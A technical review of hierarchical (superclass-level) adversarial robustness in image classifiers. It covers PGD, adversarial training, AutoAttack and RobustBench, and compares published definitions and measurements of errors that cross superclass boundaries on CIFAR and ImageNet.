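# Hierarchical adversarial robustness: measuring attacks on image classifiers at the superclass level

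## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and class taxonomies

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers usually measure resistance to such attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. This measure counts all wrong labels equally, so mistaking an oak for a pine lowers robust accuracy as much as mistaking a fish for a truck. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) contrasted these two errors in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* and argued that the second is worse. They also considered driving, where confusing a pedestrian with a car could kill someone but confusing a car with a bus probably would not.

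They proposed grouping the labels in a taxonomy and asking whether an attack pushes the prediction out of the correct group. Hierarchical adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its prediction inside that group. A fine class is one of the labels that the classifier predicts, such as "oak", and a superclass (also called a "meta-class" or "coarse class") is a group of fine classes, such as "trees". Two classifiers with the same robust accuracy could differ greatly in hierarchical robustness, since one might mostly confuse trees with other trees while the other confuses fish with trucks. How often this happens and how to measure it depend on how attacks work and on what one can conclude from a robustness score.

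### The attacker's budget, access and goal

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an image $z$ that satisfies

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d,$$

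where $g_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $d(x,z)$ is the distance between the two images. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The last condition keeps $z$ a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1.

Most work uses one of two distances. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical ℓ2 budget for small images is 0.5. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 colour values, this lets the attacker change one value by half its range or every value by a little over 2 steps. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so the usual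 ℓ∞ budget allows larger changes when they are spread over the whole picture. Neither norm is a good measure of what people see, but Ma and colleagues use them, as nearly everyone does, because perceptual distance is hard to measure.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. Robustness tests normally allow white-box access, because a defence that depends on secrecy could fail once attackers learn the secret.

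An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Robustness tests use untargeted attacks by default, and in this report "ordinary attack" means an untargeted attack that tries only to make the fine label wrong. If the image shows a fish, such an attack succeeds whether the classifier labels it a truck or another kind of fish.

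### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the common tool for both testing and training. It relies on the loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label $y$. (The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$.) Training a network lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters. PGD holds the parameters fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

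$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget by adding a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each colour value. It then computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the direction of change that increases the loss for each colour value. The sign function keeps only this direction, so each value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. The attack repeats the gradient computation, update and projection for a fixed number of steps.

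Suppose a colour value is 120 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The random start might put the value at 117. If the gradient points upward every time, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, but the projection limits it to 128. The attack changes all the other values at the same time, each in its own direction.

A targeted version needs two changes. The attacker replaces the true label with the target label $\hat{y}$ and subtracts the step, so that the loss for the target falls:

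$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, \hat{y})\big)\right).$$

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist.

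### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training procedure. At each step, the trainer runs PGD on the current batch of images and updates the network on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

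in which the inner maximum is the attack $\delta$ and the outer minimum is the choice of network parameters $\theta$. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network against 7 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the main alternative, TRADES, in 2019. It trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the classifier's outputs on that image and on an attacked copy. A constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty and so controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In tests by Ma and colleagues on a small CIFAR-10 network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.64% to 75.61% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 16.52% to 45.38%.

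Both methods lower accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust networks with ordinarily trained ones. When the architectures were identical, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The quantity of interest is the share of test images for which *no* image within the budget fools the classifier. Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label and $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of images the attacker may produce from $x$. Over $n$ test images with true labels $y_i$, true robust accuracy is

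$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(z) = y_i \text{ for every } z \in B_\epsilon(x_i)\big].$$

Nobody can check every $z$ by trial. An attack $A$ tries some candidates and returns one image $A(x_i)$, and the evaluator reports

$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

If the classifier is right on every allowed image, it is right on the one the attack returned, so $R \le R_A$. The converse fails because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. Robust accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a stronger attack can only tighten it. Ma and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use the attack that gives the lowest robust accuracy.

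In the documentation for *RobustBench*, their collection of robust networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run several attacks on one network, using the same 50 CIFAR-10 images each time. Simple PGD leaves 29 images correctly labelled. An improved version of PGD leaves 27, and a second attack with a different loss then causes one more to be misclassified.

A lower bound requires a mathematical proof covering all the allowed images, and no useful proof is available for most networks. Croce and Hein report bounds that nearly meet for one network that classifies handwritten digits. A proof guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and their best attack leaves 93.96%. The gap between the bounds is usually much wider for photographs.

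### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Weak attacks had made many defences look better than they were. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are variants of PGD that set the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets, in turn, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

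The variety of attacks matters because cross-entropy can leave PGD with no direction to follow. When a network gives the true class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction or adding robustness. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full set. AutoAttack's second PGD variant avoids the problem by using a loss built from a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive constant.

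Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all cases but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. Adversarial training held up fairly well. A network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one trained with TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Some other defences fell to zero or close to it.

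AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers under untargeted attack. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, since its maintainers want the best known figure for each network. These are the top entries in the tables that Croce and colleagues distribute:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Fine robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
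| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinarily trained network in the same CIFAR-10 tables has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

The ranking seems to have changed little recently. Bunzel's July 2026 study uses 186 networks from RobustBench and lists no CIFAR-10 entry later than 2024. It ranks the MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28%, whereas the distributed tables rank it second with 73.10%. The difference may arise because Bunzel used the AutoAttack figure and the tables use the result of a stronger, tailored attack, but neither source explains it.

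RobustBench reports clean and robust accuracy for fine labels but has no superclass score. The top CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 24.78% of the images before any attack, and the attack lowers its accuracy by another 32.56 percentage points. Readers can't tell from the leaderboard alone how many of those errors stay within a superclass, such as one kind of tree mistaken for another. Many of the networks are free to download, so researchers could compute a superclass score if they chose a taxonomy and a suitable attack.

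### The datasets and their taxonomies

CIFAR-10 has the simplest taxonomy. Ma and colleagues divide its ten classes into six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). With only two superclasses, a wrong label often falls in the correct superclass by chance. For example, five of the nine wrong labels for a cat are also animals.

CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five fine classes each. "Trees" contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, and "fish" contains aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark and trout. Only 4 of the 99 wrong labels for an oak are trees, so a random wrong label is much less likely to stay in the superclass than on CIFAR-10. Some of the groupings are debatable. For example, bus and streetcar belong to different vehicle superclasses. Ma and colleagues also use a reduced version, CIFAR-100-5x5, which keeps 25 fine classes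 in five superclasses: fish, vehicles, people, trees and insects.

Most robustness research uses a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Its builders took the classes from WordNet, a database of English words that links each noun to more general ones. For example, a Siberian husky is a sled dog, which is a working dog, and the levels above that include "dog", "mammal" and "animal". Some branches of this hierarchy are much longer than others, and WordNet doesn't mark any level as the superclass level, so anyone who wants superclasses for ImageNet has to choose which of the more general categories to use.

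iNaturalist-H contains photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, and its taxonomy comes from biology. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, used it to study how serious the errors under attack are. Its 1,010 species are the leaves of an eight-level tree. According to the paper's *Supplemental Material*, the levels below the root hold 3 kingdoms, 4 phyla, 9 classes, 34 orders, 57 families, 72 genera and then the species. The branches are very uneven, and so is the supply of pictures, with as few as 13 images for one species and as many as 352 for another. On a tree this deep, a wrong prediction can leave the right genus and still be in the right family, or leave the family and still be in the right order.

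## What a hierarchical adversarial example is

A hierarchical adversarial example is a slightly changed image whose predicted label lies outside the true superclass. An altered image of an oak qualifies if the classifier labels it "truck", but not if the label is "pine", which is in the same superclass as oak. The two published definitions differ on how to treat images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

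### Two definitions

Write $S(y)$ for the superclass of fine class $y$, meaning the set of all fine classes in its group, including $y$ itself. For an oak in CIFAR-100 this is the set of five tree classes. Let $x$ be a clean image with true fine class $y$, let $x'$ be a changed version of it, and let $f$ again give the predicted label. Ma and colleagues require four things of a hierarchical adversarial example:

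1. The classifier labels the clean image correctly: $f(x) = y$.
2. People cannot tell $x'$ from $x$.
3. The classifier labels the changed image incorrectly: $f(x') \neq y$.
4. The wrong label belongs to a different superclass: $f(x') \notin S(y)$.

In practice, a perturbation budget replaces the second condition. The third is redundant because $y$ is in $S(y)$, so any label outside $S(y)$ already differs from $y$. But the first three conditions are the paper's definition of an ordinary adversarial example, so the list shows what the hierarchical version adds.

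Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, use a shorter definition. For them $x'$ is a "superclass adversarial example" of $x$ if

$$f(x') \notin S(y) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x') \le \epsilon.$$

The prediction on the clean image, $f(x)$, does not appear.

If a classifier labels an oak "pine" before any attack, and a change within the budget turns the label into "truck", the result is a superclass adversarial example for Kumano and colleagues. It is not a hierarchical adversarial example for Ma and colleagues, because their first condition fails. Kumano and colleagues' shorter definition seems better here, because the classifier had the right superclass until the attack changed it.

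The shorter definition can count an unaltered image as an adversarial example of itself. If the classifier already labels a clean photograph of an oak "truck", that photograph satisfies the formula with a distance of zero. Ma and colleagues exclude this case, which fits the ordinary meaning of an attack.

Ma and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on clean CIFAR-100 images. It predicted the right fine class for 58.62% of them and the right superclass for 69.81%. So before any attack, it predicted the wrong fine class but the right superclass for 11.19% of the images, and the wrong superclass for 30.19%. On the 25-class version of the dataset, the fine class was wrong but the superclass right for 24.12% of the images.

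The same ambiguity exists for ordinary adversarial examples. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction with. A "prediction change" definition uses the classifier's prediction on the original image, a "corrupted instance" definition uses the original image's true label, and an "error region" definition uses the changed image's true label. Kumano and colleagues use a corrupted-instance definition at the superclass level. Ma and colleagues require the prediction on the original image to be correct, which makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent for ordinary adversarial examples, and also for hierarchical ones if the superclasses don't overlap.

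A definition based only on changes in the prediction would count any move from one superclass to another. It would handle the oak labelled "pine" sensibly, but it would also count an attack that changes an oak's predicted label from "truck" to "maple", even though this corrects the superclass.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the error-region version is hard to use because researchers usually have no labels for the changed images. It gives the same answer as the corrupted-instance version if small changes never alter an image's true class. This assumption is probably safer for superclasses than for fine classes, because a small change could conceivably make a blurry oak look like a maple but is unlikely to make it look like a truck.

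For scoring a classifier, the shorter definition is more convenient. With $B_\epsilon(x)$ again the set of images within the budget, true superclass robust accuracy over $n$ test images is

$$R^{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(z) \in S(y_i) \text{ for every } z \in B_\epsilon(x_i)\big].$$

The clean image is itself in $B_\epsilon(x_i)$, so an image classified into the wrong superclass before any attack counts as a failure. An image fails exactly when it has a superclass adversarial example in the sense of Kumano and colleagues. If an evaluator instead counted an image as robust whenever it had no hierarchical adversarial example in the four-condition sense, every image with a wrong clean label would count as robust. Jeanneret and colleagues attack only the images that their network classifies correctly, which fits the first condition but leaves open how to count the oak labelled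 "pine".

### Why leaving the superclass is never easier

Every superclass adversarial example has a wrong fine label, but many images with a wrong fine label are still in the right superclass. This nesting gives an inequality between the smallest changes that the attacker needs. Define

$$\rho_{\text{fine}}(x) = \inf\{d(x,z) : f(z) \neq y\}, \qquad \rho_{\text{super}}(x) = \inf\{d(x,z) : f(z) \notin S(y)\}.$$

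Any $z$ that qualifies for the second set also qualifies for the first, because $y \in S(y)$. The smallest distance over a set cannot be greater than the smallest distance over part of it, so

$$\rho_{\text{fine}}(x) \le \rho_{\text{super}}(x).$$

The proof assumes only that the true class belongs to its own superclass and that the predicted superclass comes from the predicted fine label, so it holds for any network, distance or taxonomy. Therefore, true superclass robust accuracy is at least as high as true fine robust accuracy at every budget.

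Reported figures can break this order because they come from imperfect attacks. Ma and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with a loss that also penalises probability outside the true superclass. Its fine accuracy was 38.26% under an ordinary PGD attack, but its superclass accuracy was 22.34% under an attack aimed at other superclasses. True robustness can't be lower for the superclass than for the fine class, because an image pushed out of its superclass also gets the wrong fine label. The superclass attack succeeded on 77.66% of the images, so fine robust accuracy is at most about 22%. The ordinary attack missed many adversarial examples and so overstated fine robust accuracy by at least about 16 points.

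Ma and colleagues keep to two levels for simplicity and note that the idea extends to deeper taxonomies. Let $S_h(y)$ be the group that contains $y$ at height $h$ of the tree, with the single class $y$ at height 0 and all the classes at the root. In the trees that Jeanneret and colleagues use, two groups at the same height never share a class, and every class belongs to one group at each height. The groups around $y$ therefore grow as one moves up:

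$$\{y\} = S_0(y) \subseteq S_1(y) \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_H(y).$$

The argument above applies to each pair of neighbouring levels, so the smallest change that moves the prediction out of the group stays the same or grows at each higher level. Robust accuracy also stays the same or rises, reaching 100% at the root, which contains every possible prediction. On iNaturalist-H, a change that switches the prediction from plant to animal also makes it wrong at the species, genus, family and every other lower level. Conversely, a proof that no allowed change moves the prediction out of the genus also holds for the family and order.

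The inequality is sometimes an equality. iNaturalist-H has four phyla in three kingdoms, so two of the kingdoms must contain only one phylum each. When an image from either of those kingdoms is misclassified into another phylum, it is also misclassified into another kingdom.

### A worked example with a linear classifier

The size of the gap between the two thresholds depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier one can calculate it by hand. Let the score for class $k$ be $g_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where the vector $w_k$ holds one weight for each colour value. On a clean image, class $a$ beats class $k$ by the margin

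$$m_{a,k} = (w_a - w_k)\cdot x + (b_a - b_k).$$

A change $\delta$ alters this margin by $(w_a - w_k)\cdot\delta$. Under an ℓ∞ budget each colour value can move by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts class $a$, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon\,\|w_a - w_k\|_1$. (The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values.) Class $k$ can therefore catch up with class $a$ only if

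$$\epsilon \ge \frac{m_{a,k}}{\|w_a - w_k\|_1}.$$

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses this bound to guarantee that no allowed change alters the prediction if the budget is below the threshold for every rival class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) derives a similar lower bound for any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable.

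Now suppose there are only three classes, oak, pine and truck, and the image shows an oak. The figures in this table are invented:

| Comparison | Margin on the clean image | ℓ1 norm of the weight difference | Budget needed to close the margin | Lowest margin at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak over pine | 0.4 | 20 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Oak over truck | 1.2 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Pine over truck | 0.8 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

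At a budget of 0.02, about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale, an attack can make the score for pine equal the score for oak, and with any larger budget it can make pine's score higher. The score for truck cannot reach oak's at any budget below 0.05, almost 13 steps. The usual budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lies between the two. At this budget an ordinary attack can change the label to "pine", but no attack can change it to "truck". The image therefore counts as a failure in fine robust accuracy and a success in superclass robust accuracy.

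(The calculation ignores the limit that colour values must stay between 0 and 1. That limit can only make the attacker's job harder, so the guarantees hold anyway, but a flip to "pine" could need more than 0.02 if many values are already near 0 or 1.)

The third row matters because beating oak is not enough for truck. To leave the superclass, a class outside it must outscore every class inside it:

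$$\text{there is a } j \notin S(y) \text{ with } g_j(z) > \max_{l \in S(y)} g_l(z).$$

With a budget of 0.06, the attacker can raise truck's score above oak's. But truck needs at least 0.08 to pass pine, so pine has the highest score and the prediction is still a tree. The superclass is therefore safe up to 0.08 in this example, although oak is safe from truck only up to 0.05. The attacker must also raise truck above both trees in the same changed image. If the changes that raise truck relative to oak lower it relative to pine, even 0.08 may not be enough.

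The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay in the true superclass if, for each outside class, the superclass contains at least one class that the outside class cannot outscore within the perturbation budget. This class may differ from one outside class to another, and it need not be the true class.

### Two ways to read off a superclass

So far, the predicted superclass has been the one that contains the fine class with the highest score. Ma and colleagues compute their superclass accuracy this way, and Kumano and colleagues also predict the class with the highest score. The other way is to add up the probabilities of the fine classes in each superclass and choose the superclass with the highest total.

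Suppose a classifier gives oak 0.30, pine 0.28 and truck 0.42. The top fine label is "truck", so the first rule predicts a vehicle. The two tree classes add up to 0.58, so the second rule predicts a tree. If the image shows an oak, only the second rule gets the superclass right. The two rules always agree when one fine class has a probability above 0.5, because its superclass then also has a probability above 0.5.

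Which rule is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) find that people turning a classifier's probabilities into a prediction often choose the top fine label even when that choice is not optimal for the measure they use to score the result. If only the superclass matters and the probabilities are accurate, predicting a tree has a 42% chance of being wrong, compared with 58% for predicting a truck.

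The most probable class may also not be the best answer when the answer has to be a fine class. Suppose a mistake within the superclass has a penalty of 1 and a mistake outside it has a penalty of 2. "Truck" then has an expected penalty of 0.58 × 2 = 1.16, and "oak" has 0.28 × 1 + 0.42 × 2 = 1.12, so "oak" is the better answer despite its lower probability. Plaud and colleagues cite a proof by Karthik and colleagues that, for penalties based on height in the tree, this cannot happen when the most probable class has a probability above 0.5. All these results assume accurate probabilities, but an attacker distorts the probabilities on purpose.

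The two rules are easy to mix up in the mathematics of attacks. Jeanneret and colleagues define the probability of a group as the sum over its fine classes, which gives the group the score

$$\log \sum_{i \in S} e^{g_i}.$$

To save computation, one of their attacks replaces this with the largest single score in the group, $\max_{i \in S} g_i$. The sum-based score is higher by up to the logarithm of the number of classes in the group, which is 1.61 for five classes. This difference can change which group scores higher. If the scores are the logarithms of the probabilities above, truck gets −0.87 with either formula, while the trees get −0.54 with the sum and −1.20 with the maximum, so the trees outscore truck only when the sum is used.

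The choice also affects the nesting result, because superclass robust accuracy is guaranteed to be at least as high as fine robust accuracy only when the superclass comes from the top fine label. If an image with the same three probabilities shows a truck, the fine label is right, but the summed probabilities give the wrong superclass, "trees". An attacker could reach this point without changing the fine label, so the smallest change to the image that alters the superclass may be smaller than the smallest change that alters the fine label.

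Some systems predict the superclass separately from the fine class. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that compares an image with short written descriptions and chooses the closest one. One set of descriptions covers fine classes, such as "horse" and "zebra", and another covers superclasses, such as "equine". The two predictions don't have to agree, so a model could choose "horse" from one set and "bag" from the other.

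Their results suggest that such disagreements happen. When they attacked their own model's superclass predictions, 57.13% remained correct. On images transferred from the superclass attack, the model had 63.34% fine accuracy. If each superclass prediction came from the fine label, fine accuracy could not exceed superclass accuracy on the same images. The size of the gap is doubtful, since 63.34% is also higher than the model's 62.14% fine accuracy on clean images, which is hard to explain. The baseline model in the same comparison had 47.20% superclass accuracy and 46.58% fine accuracy, which is consistent with superclass predictions that come from fine labels.

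### Overlapping superclasses and limiting cases

Kumano and colleagues assume that superclasses never overlap. Ma and colleagues allow overlaps, but their fourth condition refers to *the* true superclass, and an image may have several if superclasses overlap. Suppose the superclasses include "aquatic animals" (whale, shark, trout) and "mammals" (whale, wolf, mouse). If an attack changes the prediction from "whale" to "shark", the new label is still in "aquatic animals" but no longer in "mammals".

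An evaluator could count the attack as successful only if the new label shares no group with the true one. For a whale, the acceptable labels would then be all five animals. Alternatively, the evaluator could count it as successful if the new label falls outside at least one of the true label's groups. Only "whale" is in both groups, so every wrong label would count, as in an ordinary measure. Nesting holds under either rule because the true class is always an acceptable label. Summed probabilities become harder to interpret, since the probability of "whale" counts towards both groups and the group totals can add up to more than 1.

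Dong and colleagues organise the same fine classes into up to five different trees during training, so a class can have a different parent in each tree. Someone evaluating superclass robustness could do the same and report a separate score for each tree, which avoids having to decide what an overlap means.

Superclass robust accuracy also depends on the size of the superclasses. If every superclass contains a single class, then $S(y) = \{y\}$ and, as Kumano and colleagues note, superclass adversarial examples are the same as ordinary ones. If one superclass contains every class, no superclass adversarial examples exist and any classifier has 100% superclass robust accuracy. Between these extremes, merging two superclasses can raise true superclass robust accuracy but never lower it, so a high score may reflect a coarse taxonomy as much as a robust network.

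Real taxonomies can come close to the single-class extreme. Kumano and colleagues divide the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 558 superclasses, with an average of 1.79 classes each. At least 116 of these superclasses must contain only one class, because 558 superclasses with two or more classes each would require at least 1,116 classes. For images from those single-class superclasses, an ordinary attack and a superclass attack have the same goal.

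## Where ordinary attacks send the prediction

An ordinary attack counts as successful if it produces any wrong label, but in practice most of the wrong labels are close to the true one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio wrote in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that attacks which only raise the loss for the correct class can produce "uninteresting misclassifications" on ImageNet, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly wrote in a footnote to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an error such as labelling a German shepherd a Doberman "may not be meaningful".

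To get more interesting errors, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely-class attack. It picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image,

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_k\, p(k \mid x),$$

and then runs a targeted attack towards that class, moving each colour value by one step of the 0–255 scale at a time. For a well-trained network the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a dog might become an airplane. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the attack made a network called Inception v3 lose the correct label for most images even at fairly small budgets. (This test measured how often the correct label survived, not how often the target label replaced it.)

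Kurakin and colleagues thought ordinary attacks were good enough for CIFAR-10, because it has few classes and they are all very distinct. Later measurements showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

### How many errors stay in the superclass

Ma and colleagues measured the share of a network's wrong fine labels that were still in the true superclass. They did this for clean images and for images attacked with 20 steps of untargeted PGD at a budget of 8/255. The last column of the table gives the share that random wrong labels would produce.

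| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | Random wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 84.46% | 83.75% | 77.39% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 80.00% | 75.56% | 77.14% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 33.71% | 35.57% | 34.84% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 36.80% | 39.06% | 38.22% | 4.0% |

The paper compares its figures with chance rates of 50% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100, the odds of picking the right superclass at random. But a misclassified image can't receive its true label, so the chance rate on CIFAR-100 is 4 in 99. On CIFAR-10 it is 5 in 9 for an animal and 3 in 9 for a vehicle, which averages 46.7% over the ten classes. If most of the errors are on animals, the CIFAR-10 rate is somewhat higher, but it can't exceed 5 in 9, or 55.6%. The observed shares are well above chance in every case, and proportionally much further above it on CIFAR-100.

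The CIFAR-100 figures are doubtful, however. The same paper reports fine and superclass accuracy for its CIFAR-100 networks under the same attack, and the shares of errors that stay in the superclass, calculated from those accuracies, are only 24.9%, 20.9% and 20.2%. The accuracies are probably the more reliable source, because they hardly change whether the attack runs for 50, 100 or 200 steps. Without an attack, the calculated shares are 34.9%, 27.0% and 24.6%, so the attack would make errors less likely to stay in the superclass, whereas the published shares rise slightly under attack. Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the two sets of figures may come from different networks. Even the lower shares are about five times the chance rate. On CIFAR-10, the published and calculated shares agree to within about 1.5 points.

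The result is clearer on the 25-class version of CIFAR-100, where the accuracies imply that between 58% and 66% of errors under attack stay in the correct superclass. Chance would give 16.7%, because 4 of the 24 wrong classes are in that superclass. The five superclasses in this version look very different from one another. The full dataset has several superclasses of mammals and two of vehicles, so confusing two similar classes can more easily put the prediction in the wrong superclass.

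Untargeted PGD multiplies the superclass errors of Ma and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network by about 19. The network gets the fine label wrong for 7.12% of clean images and the superclass wrong for 1.07%. Under attack, it gets every fine label wrong and the superclass wrong for about 20% of images. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacked image is "just as ineffective" at harming hierarchical robustness as an unchanged one, because the share of errors that leave the superclass is similar for clean and attacked images. That share doesn't measure how many errors there are, so the conclusion goes too far.

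Errors on unattacked ImageNet images also tend to stay close to the true class. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, selected 253 ImageNet classes in ten superclasses, such as birds, dogs and trucks. A network trained to predict only the superclass was right for 96.52% of test images, while one trained to predict the fine class was right for 71.18%. If the fine-class network picks the wrong superclass about as often as the superclass network does, roughly 88% of its errors stay within the true superclass. Random errors would do so 27% of the time, which is high because 116 of the 253 classes are dogs. Attacks therefore seem mostly to increase confusions that the network already has.

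### Which classes an attack confuses

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained networks on six datasets and recorded which classes the networks confused under attack. The confusions were roughly symmetric, so if many cats were misclassified as dogs, many dogs were also misclassified as cats. Classes that were often confused usually belonged to the same superclass or had similar shapes, like the digits 6 and 8. On STL-10, whose ten classes are much like those of CIFAR-10, almost no dogs were misclassified as trucks.

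Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found the same concentration across many published defences. They attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks with one of the improved PGD variants from AutoAttack and averaged the results, and a few pairs of classes accounted for most of the errors. Some of these pairs would be close in a taxonomy, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Others (airplane and ship, deer and frog, deer and bird) mainly share a background.

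Both classes in each of these background pairs belong to the same superclass, so confusing them counts as an error within the superclass. Some of the CIFAR-10 errors counted above as staying within a superclass may therefore come from blue or green backgrounds. Tian and colleagues also suspected backgrounds, and they could make the most vulnerable class more robust by changing the background of its images.

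### Transferred attacks on ImageNet

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made the largest count of this kind in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They studied transfer, in which an attacker builds an adversarial example on one network and tries it on another. They used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks (five convolutional networks and two vision transformers) classified correctly. They attacked each image on one network with PGD and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that seeks a small ℓ2 change. Whenever another network mislabelled the result, they recorded the label it gave, which produced 289,244 transferred adversarial examples.

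They then used WordNet to check whether the wrong label was in the same group as the true one. The chance column shows how often this would happen if every wrong label were equally likely, which is 129 out of 999 for the 130 canine classes.

| WordNet group | Classes in group | Errors that stay in the group | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
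| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% |
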